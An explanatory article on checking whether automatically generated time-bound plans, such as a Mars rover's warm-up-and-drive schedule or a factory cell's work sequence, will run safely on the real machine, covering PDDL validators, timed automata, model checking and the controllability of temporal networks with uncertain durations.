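# Checking that AI-generated plans are safe to run on rovers, spacecraft and factory cells

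## What are a plan, a planner and a timed platform?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and returns a plan, which specifies which actions to carry out and when. Some planners search through sequences of actions, some solve a set of constraints, and some use a language model to write the plan. The platform is the machine that carries out the plan, together with its control software and the surroundings that affect it. A planner works from a simplified description of the platform, called the planning model, so engineers check plans against a fuller description, called the platform model, before the machine runs them.

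### A drive before a radio pass

NASA's rover Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes an example day on which the rover heats its drive motors, drives, photographs its new surroundings and sends data to an orbiter overhead. The motors must reach a safe temperature before the rover uses them, and this takes longer in the cold of the morning (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*). The orbiter passes overhead at a predicted time of day, which the rover cannot change, and the link carries up to 2 megabits per second (NASA, *Mars Relay Network*). A ten-minute pass therefore carries at most 1.2 gigabits, and pictures that come too late must wait for another orbiter.

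A plan for such a day can be time-triggered, giving every action a fixed start time and duration, or flexible, giving ranges of allowed times. The times below are invented, and the durations are the same in both columns.

| Action | Time-triggered plan | Flexible plan |
|---|---|---|
| Warm the motors | start 11:00, last 60 min | start between 10:30 and 11:30 |
| Drive | start 12:05, last 90 min | start 1 to 20 min after warming ends |
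| Take pictures | start 13:40, last 20 min | start after the drive ends, by 14:40 |
| Send | start 15:00, last 10 min | start 15:00 |

Planners often store the flexible form as a simple temporal network, a set of events with minimum and maximum delays between pairs of them.

Perseverance has used both forms of plan. Until October 2023, operators sent the rover a master sequence with fixed times for activities, heating and sleep (Parjan and Gaines, 2024, *In OBP We Trust*). The plan file that replaced this sequence gives time windows and constraints, and software on the rover picks the times. Fixed times had forced operators to allow extra time for every step. On the older rover Curiosity, activities took on average 28% less time than predicted (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020, *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*).

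### Actions that take time

Each row of the table is a durative action, which is an action that takes time. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) defines a durative action by a start event, an end event, a condition that must hold throughout, and lower and upper bounds on the duration. Each event has its own preconditions and effects. A time-triggered plan is a set of triples (action, start time, duration). The platform receives a simpler list of timed commands, one for the start and one for the end of each action, so the four actions in the table make eight commands.

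Most researchers write such actions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. A PDDL domain description lists the possible actions, and a separate problem description lists the objects, the initial state and the goal, so one domain serves many problems. Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, set out the version with time, which they built for a planning competition in 2002. Here is the drive in that version, much shortened:

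```
(:durative-action drive
  :parameters (?r - rover ?a ?b - place)
  :duration (= ?duration 90)
  :condition (and (at start (at ?r ?a))
                  (at start (motors-warm ?r))
                  (over all (motors-warm ?r)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (at ?r ?a)))
               (at end (at ?r ?b))))
```

The rover must be at place a when the drive starts, and it stops being there at that moment. It is at place b only when the drive ends. The motors must be warm at the start and throughout the drive. The code needs both lines about the motors because "over all" covers only the time strictly between start and end.

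The language also requires a gap between warming and driving, which is five minutes in the time-triggered plan. Fox and Long's "no moving targets" rule forbids two actions from using a value at the same instant if one of them is changing it. Warming changes the motors' status to warm at exactly 12:00, so the drive must start after that, if only by a second. Fox and Long are similarly cautious about energy. In their own rover example, a drive subtracts all its energy at the start, though the motors draw it gradually, and recharging adds its energy only at the end. No other action can then spend energy that the drive will need.

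*The Case for Durative Actions* (2011), a commentary on the language, objects that an action can't require a condition over only part of its duration or have an effect partway through. Fox and Long answer that the modeller can split an action that needs either into several smaller ones. The commentary replies that this approach ignores how people model and run complex systems.

Activities in Perseverance's scheduler have much the same parts as PDDL actions, although the scheduler does not use PDDL. Agrawal and colleagues list a priority, a predicted duration, windows of allowed start times, rates of energy and data use, other activities that must succeed first, and rover states that the activity needs or sets. An activity can also reserve equipment, such as the arm, so that no other activity can use it at the same time. The scheduler adds any heating an activity needs without operators requesting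 it, and drops the activity if the heating does not fit.

### Planner, executive and controllers

More software sits between the planner and the motors, usually in layers. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes a three-layer arrangement that several groups had reached more or less independently around 1990, and explains it by the information each layer keeps. The planner, at the top, holds predictions. The executive, in the middle, sends the plan's commands and records what has happened so far. The controllers, at the bottom, connect sensors to motors in tight loops and store as little as possible, because stored information can stop matching the world.

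The layers also run at different speeds. Gaines reports that making a schedule on Perseverance took 6 seconds on average in the first year and can take tens of seconds. The executive runs about once a second. It starts and stops activities, and it may move an activity earlier if the rover is idle or later if the activity is not ready to start. Separate programs below it run the command sequences and control the heaters and motors. The planner can look up the communication windows but can't change them, so "Send" has a fixed time even in the flexible plan.

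This division of labour leaves a gap between the planner and the lower layers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) gives the example of a factory robot that needs its camera to grasp a workpiece. The camera takes some seconds to start. The lower layers control the camera but do not have the rest of the plan, so they switch it on only when the command to grasp arrives, and the robot has to wait. The planner has the whole plan, but its model normally treats grasping as a single step and leaves out the camera start-up. To solve this, Hofmann describes the platform's timing in a separate model.

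### The platform as a timed automaton

Such a model is usually a timed automaton, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in 1994. It is a state machine with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition between states can reset some clocks to zero, and it can have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must be true for the transition to happen. A state can have an invariant, a condition on the clocks that must stay true while the machine is in that state, so it limits how long the machine can stay there. At any moment the automaton either lets time pass or takes a transition, which takes no time. Some transitions are labeled with a command from the plan. Others are internal, and the platform takes them on its own.

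Hofmann's camera has three states: off, starting up for 4 to 6 seconds, and on. The rover's motor heater could look like this, with one clock c that counts minutes (the numbers are again invented):

- OFF is the initial state. The command "start warming" leads to WARMING and resets c.
- WARMING has the invariant c ≤ 60. An internal transition with the guard c ≥ 40 leads to WARM and resets c.
- WARM has the invariant c ≤ 30. The command "start drive" is possible only here, and from then on the heating that accompanies the drive takes over. If no such command has come when c reaches 30, an internal transition leads back to OFF.

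The command "end warming" can be issued in every state and has no effect, so the plan cannot influence how long warming takes. It takes 40 to 60 minutes, depending on the weather and the state of the motors. In the planning model, warming always took 60 minutes and the motors then stayed warm permanently.

The time-triggered plan starts warming the motors at 11:00. At the fastest, they are ready at 11:40 and the heater switches off at 12:10. At the slowest, they are ready at 12:00. A drive command strictly between 12:00 and 12:10, such as 12:05, therefore works in every case. A drive at 12:15 fails whenever the motors warm up in 45 minutes or less. A planner that allows only for delays would miss this failure, because it happens when the motors warm up quickly.

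Someone can do this by hand for one heater, but a real platform has many components that run at once. Model checking automates the work. A model checker takes a model and a property, here "the heater is in WARM whenever the drive command arrives", and searches all behaviours of the model for one that breaks the property. If it finds one, it returns that behaviour as a counterexample. For the 12:15 drive, that could be a run in which the heater reaches WARM at 11:42, returns to OFF at 12:12 and is still off three minutes later. If the search finishes without finding a counterexample, the property holds for the model.

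The search can finish, even though a clock can show infinitely many values, because guards compare clocks only with whole numbers. The checker can therefore group together all clock readings that lie between the same whole numbers and whose fractional parts come in the same order. For two clocks and no constant above 2, Hofmann counts 44 groups, made up of 9 points, 22 line segments and 13 open areas. The heater model has a clock and no thermometer because adding a temperature that follows a differential equation would make it a hybrid automaton. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it can reach a given state. Timed automata leave out such physical detail so that a computer can, in principle, always answer this question.

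A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be made true. It returns either values that make the formula true, called a model of the formula, or the answer "unsatisfiable". Let w be the number of minutes the motors take to warm up. The drive at 12:15 comes 75 minutes after warming starts, and the platform can refuse it if some w satisfies 40 ≤ w ≤ 60 and either w ≥ 75 or w + 30 ≤ 75. A solver could return w = 42, the counterexample above. For the drive at 12:05, 65 replaces 75 and the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that no warm-up time from 40 to 60 minutes can make the plan fail. Panjkovic and colleagues instead use a solver to find a plan, so the values it returns are the plan, and "unsatisfiable" means that there is no suitable plan up to the given length.

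### Valid, executable and safe

A plan can be valid, executable or safe. It is valid if it reaches the goal and breaks no rule of the planning model, which a plan validator can check without a model of the platform. It is executable if the platform can accept every command at its planned time, whatever the platform has done on its own before then. The drives at 12:05 and 12:15 are both valid, but only the first is executable. A plan is safe if the platform model cannot reach a forbidden state under it. On Perseverance, a forbidden state might be a battery charge below the operators' minimum.

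Panjkovic and colleagues separate the three with a small factory example. A machine must complete two Work steps of 20 time units each while a longer Process action is running. After a Work step, a component has to cool before the next one, for 10 units if the machine just waits or for 2 if the plan contains a Cooldown action. In addition, the platform can enter a forbidden state once the process has run for more than 50 units. All three of their plans are valid:

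| Plan | First Work | Second Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | 1 to 21 | 22 to 42 | not executable: the component has cooled for only 1 unit |
| Long pause | 1 to 21 | 32 to 52 | unsafe: the platform can reach the forbidden state at 53, before the process ends at 55 |
| Cooldown between the steps | before the Cooldown | after the Cooldown | executable and safe |

The Cooldown action has no effect in the planning model, so a planner with only that model has no reason to include it in the plan.

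This definition of safety covers the platform's behaviour only up to the plan's last command. If a plan leaves a heater on and the damage comes an hour later, the plan still counts as safe unless the modeller adds a closing command or makes "heater still on" a forbidden state.

Reaching the goal and staying safe are questions of different logical shape. For the goal, the planner has to find one plan that works. Safety and executability are claims about everything the platform might do under that plan. Panjkovic and colleagues call this the "exists-forall" nature of the problem:

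*There is a plan such that the plan is valid and, for every behaviour of the platform under that plan, the platform accepts each command at its time and enters no forbidden state.*

A single bad behaviour refutes the second half, but successful test runs cannot prove it unless they cover every behaviour. It is easy to ask by mistake the weaker question of whether at least one behaviour of the platform fits the plan, or to choose that question because it takes less work to answer. Panjkovic and colleagues point out that earlier work by Viehmann, Hofmann and Lakemeyer checks this weaker condition. The drive at 12:15 would pass that check because it works if the warm-up takes 50 minutes.

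## Why can a plan that passes the planner's own check still fail on the machine?

A plan validator would pass the rover plan that starts driving at 12:15, although the motor heater may be off by then. The validator checks a finished plan against the planning model, event by event, and reports any rule the plan breaks. Engineers use validators because planners have bugs and because people also write plans by hand.

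### What a plan validator does

The procedure follows Fox and Long's definition of a valid plan. For the time-triggered rover plan, with its drive at 12:05, it goes like this:

1. Split every action into a start event and an end event, check that the model allows its duration, and sort the events by time. The rover's eight events run from 11:00, when warming starts, to 15:10, when sending ends.
2. Between each pair of neighbouring events, add a test of the conditions that the running actions need throughout. The drive runs from 12:05 to 13:35, so the validator tests in that interval that the motors are warm.
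3. Begin with the initial state and take the events in order. Test each event's conditions in the state just before it, then apply its effects to get the next state. At 12:00, for instance, the motors become warm.
4. Reject the plan if two events that interfere with each other coincide or lie closer together than a minimum gap, written ε.
5. After the last event, test the goal.

If nothing changes gradually, the state stays the same between neighbouring events, so one test between them is enough. Fox and Long also require a plan to include the end of every action it starts. For example, striking a match in a dark cellar provides light at the start of the action, but the match will go out, and another action may still need the light.

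Checking a plan like this is much easier than finding one, because the validator follows a single sequence of states and a plan has only finitely many events. A program checked about 5,000 plans at the 2002 planning competition. For finding plans, however, Fox and Long cite Malte Helmert's proof that once actions can change numbers, no algorithm can decide for every problem whether a plan exists.

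The number ε is both the smallest allowed gap between interfering events and the tolerance the validator uses to compare numbers. If a plan has to do something at time √2, no planner can write that time out in full, so a validator with a tolerance of 0.01 accepts 1.41. Fox and Long considered a stricter validator that would accept a plan only if all plans with slightly different times also passed, but they report that this check takes too much computation to be practical. The validator therefore checks the plan with its times as written, not what would happen if a command went out two seconds late.

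### Battery charge and other continuous quantities

Subtracting all of a drive's energy at its start keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is too crude when solar panels charge the battery at a changing rate while several activities draw on it. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) extended their plan validator, *VAL*, to handle such cases. VAL adds up the rates of change from all running actions and solves the resulting system of differential equations for each interval between events.

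Conditions that must hold throughout now need a different test, because the charge can be above its minimum at both ends of a stretch and below it in the middle. One example from Howey and colleagues is the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for t between 0 and 3. The left side equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. VAL therefore has to check whether the expression touches or crosses zero anywhere in between.

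VAL can reliably check only some kinds of continuous change. In *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, Howey and Long (2003) guaranteed a correct answer when every continuous effect was linear, or when the effects were polynomials and no condition involved a polynomial of degree above two. A year later, VAL could also handle some exponential functions, and the group had begun to compute approximate numerical solutions for certain other equations. A pass based on an approximation gives slightly less assurance than one based on an exact solution.

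The group needed the extra functions for the British Mars lander Beagle 2, whose operators wrote plans by hand or with the help of software. In one example, activities early in the plan draw more power than the solar panels supply, and the charge falls below the critical level. VAL reports the intervals in which this happens and which condition the operators must restore. This advice is most useful when an action has many conditions and only one fails, for instance because nobody switched the machine on.

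### Validators with a correctness proof

A validator can have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that the validator VAL sometimes accepted wrong plans. If an action needed the fact (P OA OB) and the state contained only (P O AOB), VAL treated the condition as met, presumably because the names are identical when run together. It also rejected some valid plans whose actions had no preconditions. Neither bug had shown up on the competition problems, although VAL crashed on 111 of them.

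Abdulaziz and Lammich defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if a small core can confirm every step. They wrote a validator and proved that it accepts a problem and plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets the definition. A person still has to read the definition and agree with it, but the part that defines when a plan is valid takes about 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of C++ in VAL. The proof does not cover the code that reads the input files or displays the answer. On most competition problems, the new validator ran about as fast as VAL.

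That validator handles only plans without time. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) did the same for durative actions in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*. Their validator agreed with VAL on every plan they tried from the 2014 competition domains. It was always slower than VAL but never took more than a second.

Abdulaziz and Koller's validator does not use ε, the minimum gap that VAL requires between interfering events. It calculates with exact fractions and requires only that the gap be greater than zero. Abdulaziz and Koller count this as an improvement, since VAL rejects good plans if the user sets ε too high. For a machine it can be a drawback, because a plan with a gap of a billionth of a second passes, and no executive can keep to it. The validator also leaves out numerical quantities, so it cannot check battery charge. VAL can check such quantities,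 but it has not been proved correct.

Even a perfect validator certifies only a conditional statement:

*If the initial state is as described, every event happens at its written time and every action has exactly the effects in the planning model, then all conditions hold when they are needed and the goal holds at the end.*

Fox and Long call a plan "executable" if all its events can occur in the planning model. This is a weaker property than acceptance by the platform. By their definition, an executable plan produces exactly one sequence of states, but a platform that takes steps on its own can produce many sequences from the same plan.

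### The factory plans, event by event

The factory example of Panjkovic and colleagues shows how much can go wrong after a pass. Between the two 20-unit Work steps, the heated component needs 10 units of waiting or a 2-unit Cooldown, and the process should not run for more than 50 units. Here are the event times of their two bad plans, next to a schedule with Cooldown that works:

| Event | Short pause | Long pause | With Cooldown |
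|---|---|---|---|
| Process starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First Work starts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First Work ends | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Cooldown | none | none | 22 to 24 |
| Second Work starts | 22 | 32 | 25 |
| Second Work ends | 42 | 52 | 45 |
| Process ends | 45 | 55 | 46 |

Here, a validator tracks only whether the process is running and how many Work steps are complete. In all three columns, the process runs throughout both Work steps and the count reaches two, so all three plans pass. A planner that optimizes for short plans would even choose the first, which finishes earliest and has the fewest actions.

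The platform rejects the short-pause plan's command at time 22 because the component is still hot. It accepts every command in the long-pause plan, but the platform can still enter the forbidden state between the end of the second Work step at time 52 and the end of the process at time 55.

No other waiting time helps. Suppose the first Work step starts s units after the process. It ends at s + 20, so the second can start at s + 30 at the earliest and end at s + 50. Panjkovic and colleagues do not allow two events at the same instant, so s is greater than zero and the second Work step ends after 50. Work requires the process to keep running until then, so the forbidden state can be reached.

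With Cooldown, the two Work steps and the cooling take 42 units instead of 50. The remaining 8 units are enough for the small gaps between events. The schedule in the table ends the process at 46, with 4 units to spare.

### Kinds of gap between the plan and the machine

The heat in the factory is an internal state that the planning model omits. Panjkovic and colleagues built a second test problem around another omitted state, the standby mode of a robot's communication unit. The robot has to send messages from several locations. Moving to the next location takes 1 time unit, and skipping ahead takes 100. After 30 time units without a message, the communication unit goes into standby, and the safety property forbids waking it because that would use too much energy. The planning model has no standby mode, so a planner can return a plan that sends a message, skips ahead and sends another. This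 plan is valid in the planning model but unsafe on the robot, because the second message wakes the communication unit.

Other plans fail because the planner rounds off time. The rover's planning model lists warming as exactly 60 minutes, though it can take 40. Even events a millisecond apart can fall into the same cycle on an executive that runs once a second, as Perseverance's roughly does. The order in which the platform receives them may then depend on details of the code. Panjkovic and colleagues exclude plans with simultaneous events because checking them against a platform model would mean checking every possible order.

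Actions that share equipment or a resource can also clash in ways that the planning model permits. In Fox and Long's example of loading a truck, the crane must hold the cargo at the end of the action but not throughout. They chose this deliberately so that a planner could use the crane for something else in the meantime, but a real crane would have to put the cargo down and pick it up again. Fox and Long also point out that a battery of limited size needs two quantities in the model, the stored energy and the free space. If the modeller leaves out the free space, a valid plan may keep charging a full battery.

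Sometimes the platform accepts every command, but its actual state no longer matches the state the planner predicted. *Generalizing Platform-Aware Mission Planning for Infinite-State Timed Transition Systems* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues) gives the example of a truck that serves three stops, at positions 0, 100 and 200. In the planning model, a drive from the first stop to the third may last between 100 and 500 time units and always ends at the third stop. In the platform model, the distance covered equals the driving time divided by the total weight. The truck and each package weigh 1, so with one package on board, a drive of 200 time units covers a distance of only 100. The truck then unloads at the second stop, while in the planning model the package has been delivered to the third.

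A safety check on the platform model alone would miss this error, because unloading at the second stop is allowed. Panjkovic and colleagues let the safety property refer to both models, so it can require the two positions to match. In their solution, the platform drives for 400 units with one package, returns empty and fetches the other. Driving directly with both packages would take 600 units, which is over the limit.

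A plan can also be correct in both models and still fail because of the executive, the software that carries it out. The definition of an executable plan assumes that the platform has carried out every earlier command at its planned time. An executive breaks this assumption if it loses a command or sends two in the wrong order. Formal checks have found faults in the executives of real spacecraft.

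The controllers below the executive can make a plan fail even without a bug. *Plans Are Not Executions* (2026) examines robots that choose between candidate motions using a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each motion. During training, the network learns how a particular controller turns plans into motion. If the robot has a different controller, the network still ranks the candidates as if the robot had the one from training.

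*Auriga Technical Report* (2026) measures how much a robot arm's success rate falls when it has to carry out a model's decisions. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, chose objects and target positions in 210 trials of 42 tasks. In one version of the test, a special action moved the object along the chosen path without using the arm. The model did considerably better in this version, so many of the failures came from execution rather than the model's choices. The Auriga software, which shows the model the whole movement before the arm starts, closed 68.3% of the gap in success rate. The experiment shows how often execution fails on these tasks, but it can't guarantee that any single plan will work.

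### Should everything go into the planning model?

Planning models leave out detail mainly to keep the search manageable. *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* (2025) contrasts the short description of an action that a planner uses with the code that carries it out on the robot, which may include motion planning and its own error handling. Each added detail can multiply the number of states. Ten details with two possible values each, such as hot or cool, multiply it by up to 1,024. This adds little work for a validator, which follows one sequence of states, but a planner has to search among many. The organisers of the 2002 competition left out continuous effects and spontaneous events because the planners of the time could not handle them.

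Even so, leaving out the heat in the factory looks like a mistake that the modeller should correct, and the correction would be easy. The modeller adds a fact "component is cool", which Work requires at its start and then removes. Cooldown restores it after 2 units, and a new Wait action restores it after 10. If the model also limits Process to 50 units, the planner can find the schedule with Cooldown by itself, and an ordinary validator rejects both bad plans. For a platform with a few fixed delays, it is sensible to put these details into the planning model.

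*Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) presents PDDL+, a language for more complicated platforms, in which a modeller can describe processes that run over time and events that happen by themselves. The rover's heater switching itself off after 30 minutes would be such an event, and the planner could not choose or prevent it directly. *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events* (Howey, Long and Fox) covers how to check plans against models with interacting continuous processes. Planning with PDDL+ is harder. Fox and Long define its meaning through hybrid automata, so it lacks the guarantee of an answer that timed automata offer.

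The main difficulty is that somebody has to choose the uncertain durations, and a faster computer would not change that. Suppose the modeller gives warming a duration between 40 and 60 minutes, as PDDL2.1 allows. The planner then picks a value that makes its plan work. With 50 minutes, the motors are warm from 11:50 to 12:20, so a drive at 12:15 is valid and the validator passes it. On Mars, the planner does not control how long the warming takes. Fox and Long's match example also has a flexible duration, but the planner can reasonably choose that one because whoever holds the match can blow it out early. PDDL2.1 has no way to mark a duration as determined by the platform.

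So the extra detail helps only if the planner also searches for a plan that works for every value. Conformant planners do this for actions with uncertain outcomes, but Panjkovic and colleagues know of no conformant planner that handles time.

A modeller can get around this by working out the safe times in advance. For the heater, the drive must start more than 60 and less than 70 minutes after warming begins, and a planning model can include this rule without modelling the heater. The planner's search stays fast, and every drive that obeys the rule works. But someone has to derive the rule correctly, and derive it again whenever an engineer changes the heater's settings. When several components affect one another, this soon becomes a calculation that a model checker does better than a person.

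Another way to have a single model is to let the planner use the robot's own procedures. *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* does this for a robot that collects objects from tables and has to recover when navigation or perception fails. The planner and the acting software share one description of how to collect an object, so they cannot work from different versions. Such systems make their choices while the robot is running. Panjkovic and colleagues contrast this approach with their own aim, a guarantee for all platform behaviours before the plan starts.

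They also tested whether it is better to solve everything at once. One version of their program put the planning model and the platform model into a single formula and gave it to an SMT solver. The other version let an ordinary planner propose plans, checked each one against the platform model, and used failed checks to limit what the planner proposed next. With four hours per problem, the single formula solved 87 problems and the separate planner and checker solved 130. Part of the difference comes from the planner's search method, which usually finds plans much faster than solving a formula does. The result still supports using a coarse planning model with a separate platform check, at least on the factory and rover problems they tried.

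## How can a plan be guaranteed when nobody knows how long its steps will take?

A guarantee for the rover's drive has to cover every warm-up time from 40 to 60 minutes. If each uncertain duration has a known minimum and maximum, a computer can decide whether the plan can be run in a way that works for every duration within those limits. The methods extend an older check for plans in which the planner can choose all the times.

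### Networks of minimum and maximum delays

*Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) sets out the theory of simple temporal networks. Each constraint limits the delay between two events and has the form Y − X ≤ d, where X and Y are the times of the events. Because d may be negative, the same form covers minimum delays. For example, "Y comes at least 60 minutes after X" becomes X − Y ≤ −60. An extra event, the origin, stands for a fixed clock time.

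Here are six constraints from the rover's flexible plan, with 10:30 as the origin and warming still fixed at 60 minutes:

| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Pictures start by 14:40 | pictures − origin ≤ 250 |
| Pictures do not start before the drive ends | drive end − pictures ≤ 0 |
| The drive takes at least 90 minutes | drive start − drive end ≤ −90 |
| The drive starts at least 1 minute after warming ends | warming end − drive start ≤ −1 |
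| Warming takes at least 60 minutes | warming start − warming end ≤ −60 |
| Warming does not start before 10:30 | origin − warming start ≤ 0 |

In the distance graph, every event is a point, and every constraint Y − X ≤ d is an arrow of length d from X to Y. The six arrows in the table form a loop. Adding their inequalities cancels all the events and leaves 0 ≤ 250 − 90 − 1 − 60, or 0 ≤ 99. This is true, so a schedule can satisfy all six constraints. If the drive took at least 200 minutes instead of 90, the sum would be 0 ≤ −11, and no schedule could satisfy them all.

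A network is consistent, meaning that at least one schedule satisfies it, exactly when its distance graph has no loop of negative length. The 200-minute drive creates such a loop, so no schedule can include it. Without a negative loop, setting each event's time to the length of the shortest path from the origin satisfies every constraint. This schedule puts each event at its latest possible time, and the shortest paths back to the origin give the earliest times. The rover's pictures can start between 13:01 and 14:40, a window of 99 minutes.

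A standard algorithm finds all the shortest paths in time proportional to the cube of the number of events, so twice as many events take about eight times as long. Dechter and colleagues also prove that once the executive has these shortest distances, it can fix the events one at a time without reaching a dead end, choosing for each event any time that the distances to the events already fixed allow.

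A simple temporal network cannot express a choice, such as "A before B or B before A". In an example from Dechter and colleagues, two commuters can each travel to work in two ways. Their combinations give four networks, one of which has a negative loop. The number of networks grows exponentially with the number of choices, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A planner can make the choices during its search and test the resulting network.

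### Strong, dynamic and weak controllability

Consistency is too weak a test for the rover because it requires only that some set of times, including the warm-up time, fits the constraints. Vidal and Fargier (1997), in *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, pointed out that the outside world sets some durations, and they replaced consistency with several kinds of controllability. In their extended networks, a step of uncertain duration has a minimum and a maximum length. The executive decides when the step starts but can only observe when it ends.

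A network is strongly controllable if one fixed schedule works for all possible durations. It is dynamically controllable if the executive can always succeed by choosing times as it goes along, knowing only the durations it has already observed. It is weakly controllable if every combination of durations has a schedule that works, even if the executive would have to know all the durations in advance to choose it. Strong controllability implies dynamic controllability, which implies weak controllability. A time-triggered plan cannot change its times, so it is guaranteed only if the network is strongly controllable.

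Three versions of the heater example show the difference. In each, the motors take 40 to 60 minutes to warm up, and the times in the table are measured from when warming starts.

| Requirement | Can a fixed time work? | Can the executive succeed by reacting? |
|---|---|---|
| The drive starts while the motors are warm, which lasts 30 minutes | yes, between 60 and 70 minutes | yes |
| The same, but the motors stay warm for only 15 minutes | no, it would have to be after 60 and before 55 minutes | yes, by driving 1 minute after they become warm |
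| A camera heater starts 5 to 15 minutes before the motors become warm | no, it would have to be by 35 and not before 45 minutes | no, the observation comes too late |

The second version is dynamically but not strongly controllable. The third is neither, but it is still weakly controllable, because an executive with advance information that the motors would need 52 minutes could start the camera heater at minute 42. No real executive has that information, so weak controllability is of little use as a guarantee.

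Reacting also requires a sensor. In the second version, the platform has to report that the motors are warm, and the report has to arrive in time. A fixed schedule that works for all durations needs no such report.

The answer is harder to see with more uncertain steps. *A note on speeding up DC-checking for STNUs* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2021) gives a small network that amounts to this problem. A long job takes 1 to 10 minutes and a short job takes 1 to 3. The short job must end 1 to 8 minutes after the long job ends, and 7 to 12 minutes after a signal that the executive can send at any time.

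If the executive could choose the durations, this would be easy. It cannot, and the network is not dynamically controllable, for the following reasons (minute 0 is the start of the long job):

1. The long job may end at minute 1. The short job must then end by minute 9, and it may take 3 minutes, so it must start by minute 6.
2. Started at minute 6, the short job may end as early as minute 7. This must be at least 7 minutes after the signal, so the executive has to send the signal by minute 0, before it has observed anything.
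3. The long job may instead take 10 minutes. The short job must end at least a minute later and may take only 1 minute, so it cannot safely start before minute 10.
4. It may then take 3 minutes and end at minute 13, which is at least 13 minutes after the signal. The limit is 12.

Hunsberger and Posenato then raise the limit from 12 to 14 minutes, which makes a strategy possible. The executive sends the signal and starts the long job at the same time. If the long job ends before minute 6, the executive starts the short job at minute 6. Otherwise, it starts the short job one minute after the long job ends. No fixed schedule would work under any limit, because the short job has to start by minute 6 in one case and no earlier than minute 10 in another.

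### How a computer checks controllability

Checking strong controllability takes little more computation than checking consistency. The computer replaces each uncertain duration with whichever bound is worse for each constraint, then looks for a negative loop. For the motors that stay warm for 15 minutes, the drive must start no earlier than 60 minutes and no later than 55, which gives a loop of length −5. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) gives the running time as on the order of the number of events times the number of constraints. It also lists weak controllability as coNP-complete, so checking it may take exponential time.

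Dynamic controllability looks harder still, since a strategy has to prescribe what to do after every possible history. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) showed that it is in fact tractable, a result they themselves had not expected. The algorithms that followed add two special arrows to the distance graph for each uncertain duration, one for its minimum and one for its maximum. They then combine neighbouring arrows by fixed rules to derive new constraints. Two of these rules correspond to steps in the examples above:

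- If an event has to come at least 5 minutes before the motors are warm, and they may be warm after 40 minutes, the event has to come by minute 35.
- If the short job must not start before the long job ends, it has to wait until it sees the long job end or until the long job's maximum of 10 minutes has passed.

The network is dynamically controllable exactly when no loop of a certain kind, which these rules can detect, has negative length.

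Later work made the check faster. Hunsberger and Posenato list three algorithms with their worst-case costs, for n events, m constraints and k uncertain durations:

| Algorithm | Worst-case cost | If k grows in proportion to n |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, 2006 | kmn + k²n² + k³n | n⁴ |
| Morris, 2014 | n³ | n³ |
| Cairo, Hunsberger and Rizzi, 2018 | mn + k²n + kn log n | n³ |

*Dynamic Controllability and Dispatchability Relationships* (Morris, 2014) gives a cubic-time algorithm for checking dynamic controllability, so the worst case is no longer of a higher order than computing all shortest paths in an ordinary network. The 2018 algorithm improves speed most when few durations are uncertain and each event has few constraints. Hunsberger and Posenato expect no further improvement in its worst case, but their new implementation ran about ten times faster in practice.

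An executive must also run the strategy in real time. Hunsberger and Posenato later found a cubic-time method for converting a controllable network into an equivalent one that the executive can follow with very little computation. They continued this work in *Recent algorithmic advances in simple temporal networks with uncertainty* (2025).

Checking these networks usually takes much more computation when they are made more expressive. Hunsberger and Posenato (2021), in *Simple Temporal Networks*, call uncertain durations the main exception. Other extensions allow either-or constraints, conditions that the executive observes during the run, or probabilities.

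### Flexible plans as games against the environment

*Analyzing Flexible Timeline-based Plans*, by Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, describes how to check flexible plans with a model checker. Each plan consists of timelines, which list the successive values of one feature of the machine, such as a spacecraft's operating mode, with a range of allowed times for each change. The researchers translate the plan into timed game automata, which are timed automata with two players. The controller takes some of the transitions and the environment takes the others, possibly at the worst moments for the plan.

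The translation has four steps:

1. Build an automaton for each feature, with one state per value and a clock that limits how long the value can last. A science observation, for example, might take between 2,160 and 4,080 seconds.
2. Build an automaton for each timeline, with one state per step of the plan and a goal state at the end. Depending on who controls the feature, the transitions belong to the controller or to the environment.
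3. Add an observer with two states, "OK" and "error". It goes to "error" if a feature has a different value from the one in the plan, or if a rule between timelines fails, for instance if the spacecraft transmits while no ground station is available.
4. Ask the model checker UPPAAL-TIGA for a strategy with which the controller always reaches the goal states and the observer stays in "OK" until then.

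If the controller can win, UPPAAL-TIGA returns a strategy that depends only on past events, so the plan is dynamically controllable. If the controller cannot win, the tool returns a strategy the environment can use to make the plan fail, which helps an engineer find the fault.

A drawback of general model checking is that the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the model, so experiments are needed to find out whether it works on realistic plans. In a first test, Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2009), in *Flexible Plan Verification*, took a plan with fixed times and replaced between 3 and 18 of them with ranges. The check took 35 to 52 milliseconds on average for plans with 10 to 35 time points. Some of the plans failed because they had too few flexible times to make up for an earlier delay.

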